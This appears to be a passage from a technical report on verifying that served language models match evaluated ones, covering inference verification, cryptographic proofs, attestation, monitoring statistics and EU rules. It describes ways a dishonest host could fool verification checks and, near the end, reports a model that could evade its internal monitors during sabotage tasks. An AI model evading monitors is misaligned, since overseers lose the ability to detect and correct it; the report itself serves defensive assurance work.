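Another approach keeps the standard kernels and fixes the shape of the batch. Many kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch's shape stays the same, so *CoRun* (2026) pads smaller batches up to a standard shape. *BlockLock* (2026), which also fixes the shape, reports an overhead of 5% to 7% on vLLM, while vLLM's own repeatable mode more than doubled the time.

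The engines' repeatable modes also don't always work. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token. vLLM's mode passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B, both engines' modes failed in all four categories. In one configuration, vLLM's scores matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the engine cut the prompt into pieces of a different size. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so this doesn't contradict vLLM's documentation, but an operator shouldn't assume that the mode works for an unlisted model. Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching can't change a result, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons.

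Even that proof doesn't show the results are right. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong tokens. If a kernel drops the most probable token, as Anthropic's TPU code sometimes did in 2025, a repeatable server will drop it every time. Repeatability would probably have made that bug, which came and went with the batch size, easier to study. But the engineers would still have needed a correct reference to know a reply was wrong.

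### Recomputing a reply and allowing for noise

When inference is repeatable, anyone with the same weights, software and type of chip can check a request by rerunning it and comparing the outputs bit for bit. *DiFR* predicts that checks will still need to tolerate small differences, because real services use several kinds of GPU and custom kernels.

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a way to check what a host ran. As the model generates a reply, the host saves a compact record of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. A checker who has the weights then runs the prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model and compares the values. This is faster than generating the reply, because the copy can process all the tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check work from untrusted computers, and reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original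 generation. Such a project can also check batches at random and penalise hosts for bad ones, which gives them a reason to be honest on every batch.

*TOPLOC* reports that its method caught every change of model, prompt or number format in its tests, with no false alarms. *DiFR* disputes part of this, finding that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses smaller changes such as quantisation. The fingerprint also can't show that the model wrote the text. A host could write a reply with a cheap model, then run the real model over it once to get a genuine fingerprint. This could still save money because a model often processes a finished text three to five times as fast as it writes one.

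*DiFR*'s main method checks the tokens themselves. It relies on the way most engines make a random draw, which is to add noise to each token's score and pick the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The random seed determines the noise, so a checker with the seed can recompute the totals. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the checker gets 5.20 for "Queens" and 5.19 for "New". If the host chose "New", the gap is 0.01, which could be due to rounding. If the host chose a token with a total of 3.20, the gap is 2.00, which is suspicious. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for honest runs.

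When the host is honest, over 98% of its tokens exactly match the checker's. The method almost perfectly separated 4-bit weights from 16-bit ones within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Tests that use only the replies, without the seed, could barely detect 8-bit weights. The host does no extra work, and the checker needs one pass through the model for each reply it samples. The largest model tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion weights.

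The checker has to trust the reference copy and the threshold. For the 30-billion-weight model, the researchers found that Hugging Face's standard software differed from vLLM about as much as an 8-bit cache did. They left the Hugging Face software out of their set of honest examples, but another checker could reasonably have included it and accepted larger differences.

The checker also needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer or an appointed auditor has these. Customers of an open model can avoid needing the seed by sending requests at temperature zero, but a dishonest host could run the advertised model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

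### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets someone check that a reply came from a particular set of weights without seeing them. The host first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights. With each reply, it then sends a proof that the reply was computed from those weights and the prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else, so the weights stay secret.

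An earlier system, zkLLM, could handle models of up to 13 billion weights, in just under 15 minutes per inference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves all the calculations of a 32-billion-weight model for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about six cents. The proof is 135 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits open models. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that keeps the weights hidden.

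Two other systems save work by proving only random samples of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the calculation into chunks, has the host commit to the values between them, and then proves a few chunks. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) samples the calculations of an ordinary floating-point engine.

| System | Largest model | What it proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg's Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Every token of a reply, including random draws | 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens |
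| Anthropic's FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights (16 billion used per token) | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | 71 to 93 times as long as reading the text, per GPU, according to Song |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama 2 70B, with at most eight tokens of text | Five of 163 chunks | 21 minutes, after about 13 hours of slow integer inference |
| Song's FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-30B-A3B, in a test that didn't hide the weights it checked | Random samples of the calculation | 1.5 seconds for that test, 7.5 minutes for a proof on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B |

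All of these except Song's prove a statement about an integer version of the model, because exact proofs work poorly with floating-point rounding. The integer version can behave quite differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked a different token first at about one position in seven. However, its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the 16-bit originals on knowledge and mathematics tests.

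A host could serve the integer version to its customers. The proof would then cover what they receive, but the developer would have to evaluate that version as a new model. If the host serves the floating-point version instead, their outputs will sometimes differ, and Song notes that an honest host then can't produce a proof.

Song's method avoids this by checking each sampled step of the floating-point calculation against a tolerance, but it gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the calculation for every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* has a similar weakness, since it picks only three of the five chunks it checks at random. If a host faked half the chunks, three random checks would miss all of the fakes about one time in eight.

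Customers have to trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, but not the host or its hardware. Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol correct in the proof checker Lean but only tested the code that implements it. Someone also has to confirm that the published commitment belongs to the model that the developer evaluated, because the proof covers only the committed weights.

### Hardware attestation

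Attestation relies on the chip instead. A processor with this feature runs software in a protected area, computes a code that identifies the software, and signs the code with a key from the manufacturer. The customer compares this code with the code for an approved version.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a GPU needs a protected area on the server's CPU to do this. It reports that NVIDIA's H100 does not protect its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, but that the later B100 protects both. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested the B200, which is from the same generation as the B100. The protection reduced throughput by 1% to 3% with a well-configured system, but by 30% to 40% with standard inference software.

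Attestation doesn't become much harder as models grow, because they run on ordinary inference software. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on a single GPU. Larger models need several GPUs with protected links between them.

Customers have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and its defences against attacks that read secrets from timing or power use. Song adds that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, two of the three kinds of chip that run Claude.

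Attestation takes little effort because it identifies the program without examining what the program does. If Anthropic's TPU servers had supported it in August 2025, the faulty software would have produced a valid signature, because it was the version Anthropic meant to run. A host running an approved copy of vLLM with the wrong chat template for Kimi K2 would also have passed. Somebody still has to show that the approved program implements the model faithfully.

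Recomputing the reply could have exposed the TPU fault if the checker had used an independent implementation. A checker who ran the same code on the same chips might have reproduced the error and accepted the reply. A cryptographic proof would have caught the fault if it covered token selection and was based on the correct selection rule. But if the developer had written the mistake into the rule, the proof would have confirmed that the host followed the faulty rule.

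### The case for accepting some variation

For ordinary use, it may be better to accept small random differences. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through Qwen3-30B-A3B under three levels of load, using standard SGLang at temperature zero. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Most chat services deliberately add far more randomness than this. If repeatability doubles the time per token, a company may need many more GPUs to produce replies that are no better on average.

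The argument is weaker for reasoning models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that an early rounding difference can lead these models to a different chain of reasoning, and that changing the batch size or GPUs can affect their accuracy.

Variation also makes faults harder to find. In the mathematics test, load alone changed the score by 0.3 percentage points, and a fault on the scale of Anthropic's early routing error might change it by about as much. An engineer who saw a drop of that size couldn't tell from the score alone whether anything was broken.

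A company could use repeatable kernels for testing and audits and standard kernels for its users. This gives engineers a stable reference with little overhead, but tests on the repeatable kernels can miss faults in the standard ones. The company would still have to check that the outputs of the two agree within a tolerance at the batch sizes that occur in service. If the overhead of 4% to 17% that Xin and colleagues report holds for other models and traffic, running the repeatable kernels for everyone might be simpler.

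## What implementation assurance would ask of a large model in service

Repeatable kernels, recomputed replies and attestation can help show which model a customer is getting. Someone still has to decide what to compare, how closely the results must match and when to repeat the comparison. Engineers working on aircraft, cars and language models have made these decisions very differently.

| Case | Comparison | Standard of sameness | Caught | Could miss |
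|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch under DO-330 (a possible check) | Sampled weight updates with those of a simple reference program | Within a tolerance | Would catch a wrong gradient | Wrong labels in the data |
| Runway sign classifier | One network's answer with a second network's | Same type of sign, overlapping boxes | Disagreements between the networks | Mistakes that both networks make |
| Helicopter networks, with an error budget | Inference model with trained model | Within a tolerance set in advance | Number formats that were too coarse | Larger differences outside the test set |
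| TensorRT in cars | Compiled engine with trained model | Cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | Object detections that changed | A fault that doubles every output |
| Verified image classifiers | Proofs in real arithmetic with PyTorch's answers | Same label throughout a region | Violations in 82 of 320 cases | Violations the search didn't find |
| BLOOM's training fault | Copies of the same weights on different GPUs | Identical values | The clipping fault, in a later reproduction | Errors in the saved file |
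| Claude's serving faults | Benchmark scores before and after a change | Same average quality | None of the three faults reliably | Faults in a small share of requests |
| Kimi K2's hosts | Each host's tool calls with the official service's | Same decisions, within normal variation | Hosts that called tools too rarely or too often | Calls with the wrong content |
| Recomputed replies (the DiFR method) | A host's tokens with a trusted copy's | Same token from the same seed, apart from rounding | 4-bit weights within 300 tokens | Mistakes that the copy shares |

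Comparing individual numbers or tokens revealed small faults quickly. Average scores are closer to what users care about, but they revealed much less. No comparison could reveal a mistake that both sides shared.

### A configuration that keeps changing

The developers of a neural network for an aircraft freeze its weights, number format and processor before approval, and that combination may then stay in service for years. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, and in August 2025 alone it changed its load balancing, TPU configuration and sampling code. A provider using three kinds of chip, two context lengths, two number formats and four ranges of batch size would have 48 combinations, not counting software versions.

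Under the European rules, moving an approved network to a new platform reopens all 12 implementation objectives. A provider that reopened them for every new kernel library would rarely complete them before the next library arrived.

EASA hasn't written its objectives for language models. Its roadmap places these models under hybrid AI, which combines several approaches, and Issue 02 of its concept paper covers only machine learning. Anyone applying the objectives to a chatbot has to adapt them.

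### Requirements for a served model

The first requirement is a record of what is running. Under objective CM-01, an aviation applicant gives version numbers to the model, data sets and data tools, controls every change, and archives the results. A language model's provider would need to record at least the following.

| Part of the configuration | What to record | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
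| Weights | A secure hash, which is a short code computed from the file | BLOOM's merged weights differed from the copies used in training |
| Precision | Number formats of the weights, the cache and the calculations | Mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic lost Claude's most probable token |
| Kernels | Chip, engine, compiler and library versions, permitted batch sizes | A compiler bug on TPUs appeared only at some batch sizes |
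| Prompt format | Chat template, tool-call parser, system prompt | vLLM left out a marker, and Kimi K2 stopped calling tools |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p threshold, penalties | Ollama's repetition penalty lowered mathematics scores |
| Routing | Which requests go to which servers and models | Short requests reached Claude's long-context servers |
| Filters | Version, thresholds, and what happens to a flagged request | Testers of Claude Fable 5 received refusals or another model's answers |

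The last row comes from *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. When a filter flagged a prompt in Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the software recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the tester had enabled a fallback. Testers had to choose whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the whole service, and the two could give different scores.

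The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* asks for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a secure hash if the provider distributes files or a web address if it runs a service. The hash identifies the weights, but a web address can stay the same while everything in the table changes. A provider could instead give each configuration its own identifier and return it with every reply. Attestation could then help confirm the identifier is genuine.

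The next requirement is a list of properties that every configuration must preserve. Some are exact: the most probable token must remain a candidate, a prompt must end with the right marker, and no reply may draw on another customer's data. Engineers can test these without deciding what a good answer is. Other properties are statistical, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

The provider should set tolerances for statistical properties before making a change. It can base them on the normal variation between runs, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2's hosts. It should also limit how many individual answers may change, regardless of the average.

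Pape and colleagues found that the inference engine alone can change how easily a model is jailbroken, so safety results should include the identifier of the configuration that produced them. A provider should extend a result to another configuration only after showing that the two configurations agree within the tolerances.

Every change then needs an impact analysis. EASA's objective RU-01 requires one before an applicant reuses a model in a new application, and a provider could do a much shorter version:

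- A change to load balancing shouldn't alter any calculation, so engineers mainly need to check where requests go.
- A new kernel calls for a comparison of token scores with a trusted implementation, at every batch size in use.
- A new number format can change the model's behaviour. In aviation it would go back to the learning stage under LM-06, so the provider should repeat the safety evaluations.
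- A new filter needs tests with harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

### What doesn't carry over

These requirements work because engineers can use the trained model as a reference. Aviation also requires tests against written requirements (IMP-11), and this approach fails for large models. AI companies publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but these descriptions can't settle every case. One might tell a model to teach chemistry but refuse to help with weapons, and reasonable reviewers will disagree about some of the requests that fall between the two. Implementation assurance can therefore show that the served model behaves like the evaluated one, but not that the evaluated one behaves well.

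Coverage is another problem. Engineers can divide the few parameters of an aircraft encounter into ranges, but nobody can divide all possible text this way. Current verifiers also can't handle networks anywhere near the size of a large model.

Part of the coverage requirement carries over if engineers apply it to the serving configuration instead of the prompts. IMP-12 calls for tests of every pair of operating conditions. If a provider has six settings, including chip, batch size and prompt length, with four values each, there are 4,096 complete combinations but only 240 pairs of values. Each test run covers 15 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all. This should expose a fault that depends on one model setting and one batch size, as long as the test can detect the fault.

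The prompt template, routing and sampling rules are ordinary software, and engineers can write complete specifications for them. This helps because many of the faults in the table of configurations came from these parts.

### How many replies a monitor needs

Tests before release will miss some faults, so a provider also has to monitor the service. Suppose 1.0% of replies normally fail some automatic check, such as whether generated code runs, and a fault raises this to 1.5%. The provider wants an 80% chance of noticing, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of prompts needed is approximately

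n = ( (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) )²

where p₀ is the normal failure rate and p₁ the higher one. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₀ = 0.010 and p₁ = 0.015,

n = ( (0.1637 + 0.1023) / 0.005 )² = 53.2² ≈ 2,830

Rarer faults need far more prompts:

| Normal failure rate | Rate with the fault | Prompts needed |
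|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.0% | 790 |
| 1.0% | 1.5% | 2,830 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 28,600 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 286,000 |

For the same relative increase, a fault that is ten times as rare takes about ten times as many prompts.

A high normal failure rate also makes faults harder to detect. If a model usually scores 80% on a benchmark and a routing fault halves its score on 0.8% of requests, the failure rate rises from 20% to 20.32%. The test would need about 97,000 prompts to detect that rise, and few benchmarks have that many.

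A narrow check can detect a fault with far fewer prompts, but only if somebody has thought of that kind of fault. Suppose 0.01% of normal English replies contain an unexpected foreign character, and a fault adds half a percentage point. If the monitor raises an alarm at the first such character, checking 315 replies gives an 80% chance of detecting the fault and a 3% chance of a false alarm. Detecting the same half-point increase took 2,830 prompts when the normal rate was 1.0%.

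The calculation for 2,830 prompts assumes that the provider knows the normal rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a fresh sample of the same size, it needs about 6,100 prompts for each version.

The provider should also test each kind of chip separately. If the fault affects one of three kinds of chip with equal traffic, the overall rate rises only from 1.0% to about 1.17%. Detecting that rise takes about 23,200 prompts, while testing the three kinds separately takes 8,490 in total.

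Frequent testing increases the number of false alarms. A provider that tested 48 configurations every hour, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would get about 58 false alarms a day. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about one a day but require 6,720 prompts per test.

A busy service receives enough requests for any of these tests. Judging the replies is harder, because automatic graders make mistakes and privacy rules may prevent engineers from reading conversations. A fixed set of test prompts avoids the privacy problem, but the prompts must take the same route through the serving stack as users' requests.

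### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons and, according to the European Commission, concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

The chapter does not mention quantisation or numerical precision, and it has no explicit rule that the evaluated version must match the served one. It acknowledges that a model can have many versions, and its risk assessments generally cover the most advanced and the most widely used. They would therefore seem to cover a quantised version that serves most customers.

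Before release, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the versions it will offer and how their risks differ. Its evaluations must also be a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test environment. The company can show this, for example, by documenting how the test environment differs from real use, which could include differences in the inference engine. It must normally also give independent evaluators access to the most capable version on the market, so they can test what customers receive.

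The rules on later changes leave more to the company's judgement. If a deliberate change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, the company must complete a new assessment before releasing it. The examples include further training, new tools and more computation per answer, all of which could make a model more capable. A move to 8-bit weights would require a new assessment only if the company had reason to believe that it materially undermined the case.

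An exemption could make it easier to overlook refusals weakened by quantisation. A model version can count as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on short capability tests and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Quantised models often score slightly lower, and a company that hadn't measured refusals wouldn't know if quantisation had weakened them. The European Commission requires a safety margin for such uncertainty but doesn't say how large.

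The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold. It could name in that list the number formats and engines its evaluations cover, which would turn a general duty into a specific rule for changes.

The chapter lists adequate sample sizes and statistical power among the signs of a sound evaluation, but the lighter tests that companies run between full assessments don't have to meet this standard. A monitoring test with 200 prompts would therefore be acceptable, even though it would detect the rise from 1.0% to 1.5% only about 8% of the time.

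### What the labs do

In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the results come from the models' final snapshots unless it states otherwise. The two models have identical weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic identifies the one tested in each part of the card. For some tests on biological and chemical weapons, it used an earlier snapshot that refused fewer requests, which it describes as representative. A snapshot is a saved set of weights, so naming one doesn't identify the number format, kernels or chips used to run the model.

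OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety benchmarks that the company ran without some of the product's safeguards. This is a cautious choice, because the model should do worse without them. The results don't show whether the product's inference engine computes the same probabilities as the tested model. According to the card, scores for older models may also come from later versions than those OpenAI tested at launch, so the same product name can cover several versions.

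On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The evaluation setup therefore needs the same configuration control as the service, since a difference between their results may otherwise come from how the test was set up.

Labs also reuse test results after small changes. In the *Scope of testing* section of its o1 system card, OpenAI applied earlier results to a later checkpoint because the training in between had been incremental. OpenAI warned that performance in production "may vary slightly" with system updates, the system prompt and other factors. The blog 4o4 AI reports that OpenAI generally treated safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses the same model with more computation per answer.

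Aviation engineers reuse evidence in a similar way, but they have to show that a change stays within a tolerance they set beforehand. The labs may set such tolerances, but these accounts don't include them.

Anthropic has proposed a US law that would make companies update their system cards when they have "substantially modified" a model. This would help if the definition of that term included changes to how a model is served that alter its behaviour. Anthropic also revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2026 to refine how it updates assessments of individual models between regular reports. It is unclear from public documents whether any lab repeats its safety evaluations when it changes the number format or chips of a released model.

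### The case for lighter assurance

Most chatbots don't need anything like aviation's level of assurance. A provider can often restore the previous version of its software within hours, while a crew can't replace a collision-avoidance network in flight. Anthropic, for example, ended the corrupted output on its TPUs by reversing the change that caused it.

Rollback helps only after someone notices the fault, though. Anthropic's routing error lasted 30 days before the company began to deploy a fix. A rollback also can't undo everything. Cloudflare couldn't take back the replies that may have exposed other customers' text, and an agent's provider may be unable to recover files that a faulty model deleted.

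Delay is a stronger argument against evaluating every serving change for severe risks. The EU chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. A company that ran one for every serving change, one after another, could make about 13 changes a year. Some of the delayed changes would be repairs, so users could be left with known faults for longer.

Implementation faults may also matter less than flaws in the model. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Serving the model without implementation faults would preserve that ability. Ordinary rounding differences barely changed accuracy in Xin and colleagues' mathematics test. A company with a limited safety budget would probably gain more from studying the model than from making its replies identical on every chip.

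But some implementation faults have larger effects. A stray marker and a default setting sharply lowered the DeepSeek model's mathematics score on Ollama. Such faults are easier to find than flaws in a model's values, because engineers have no reference to check those values against.

The amount of assurance could therefore depend on the change and on what the model is allowed to do. Every change would get quick automatic checks of the exact properties and of token scores on a few hundred fixed prompts. The provider would repeat its safety evaluations when it changed the weights, number format or filters, or when the result of a quick check fell outside its tolerance. An agent that can spend money or delete files would need tighter tolerances and a longer trial on limited traffic than a chatbot that only writes text.
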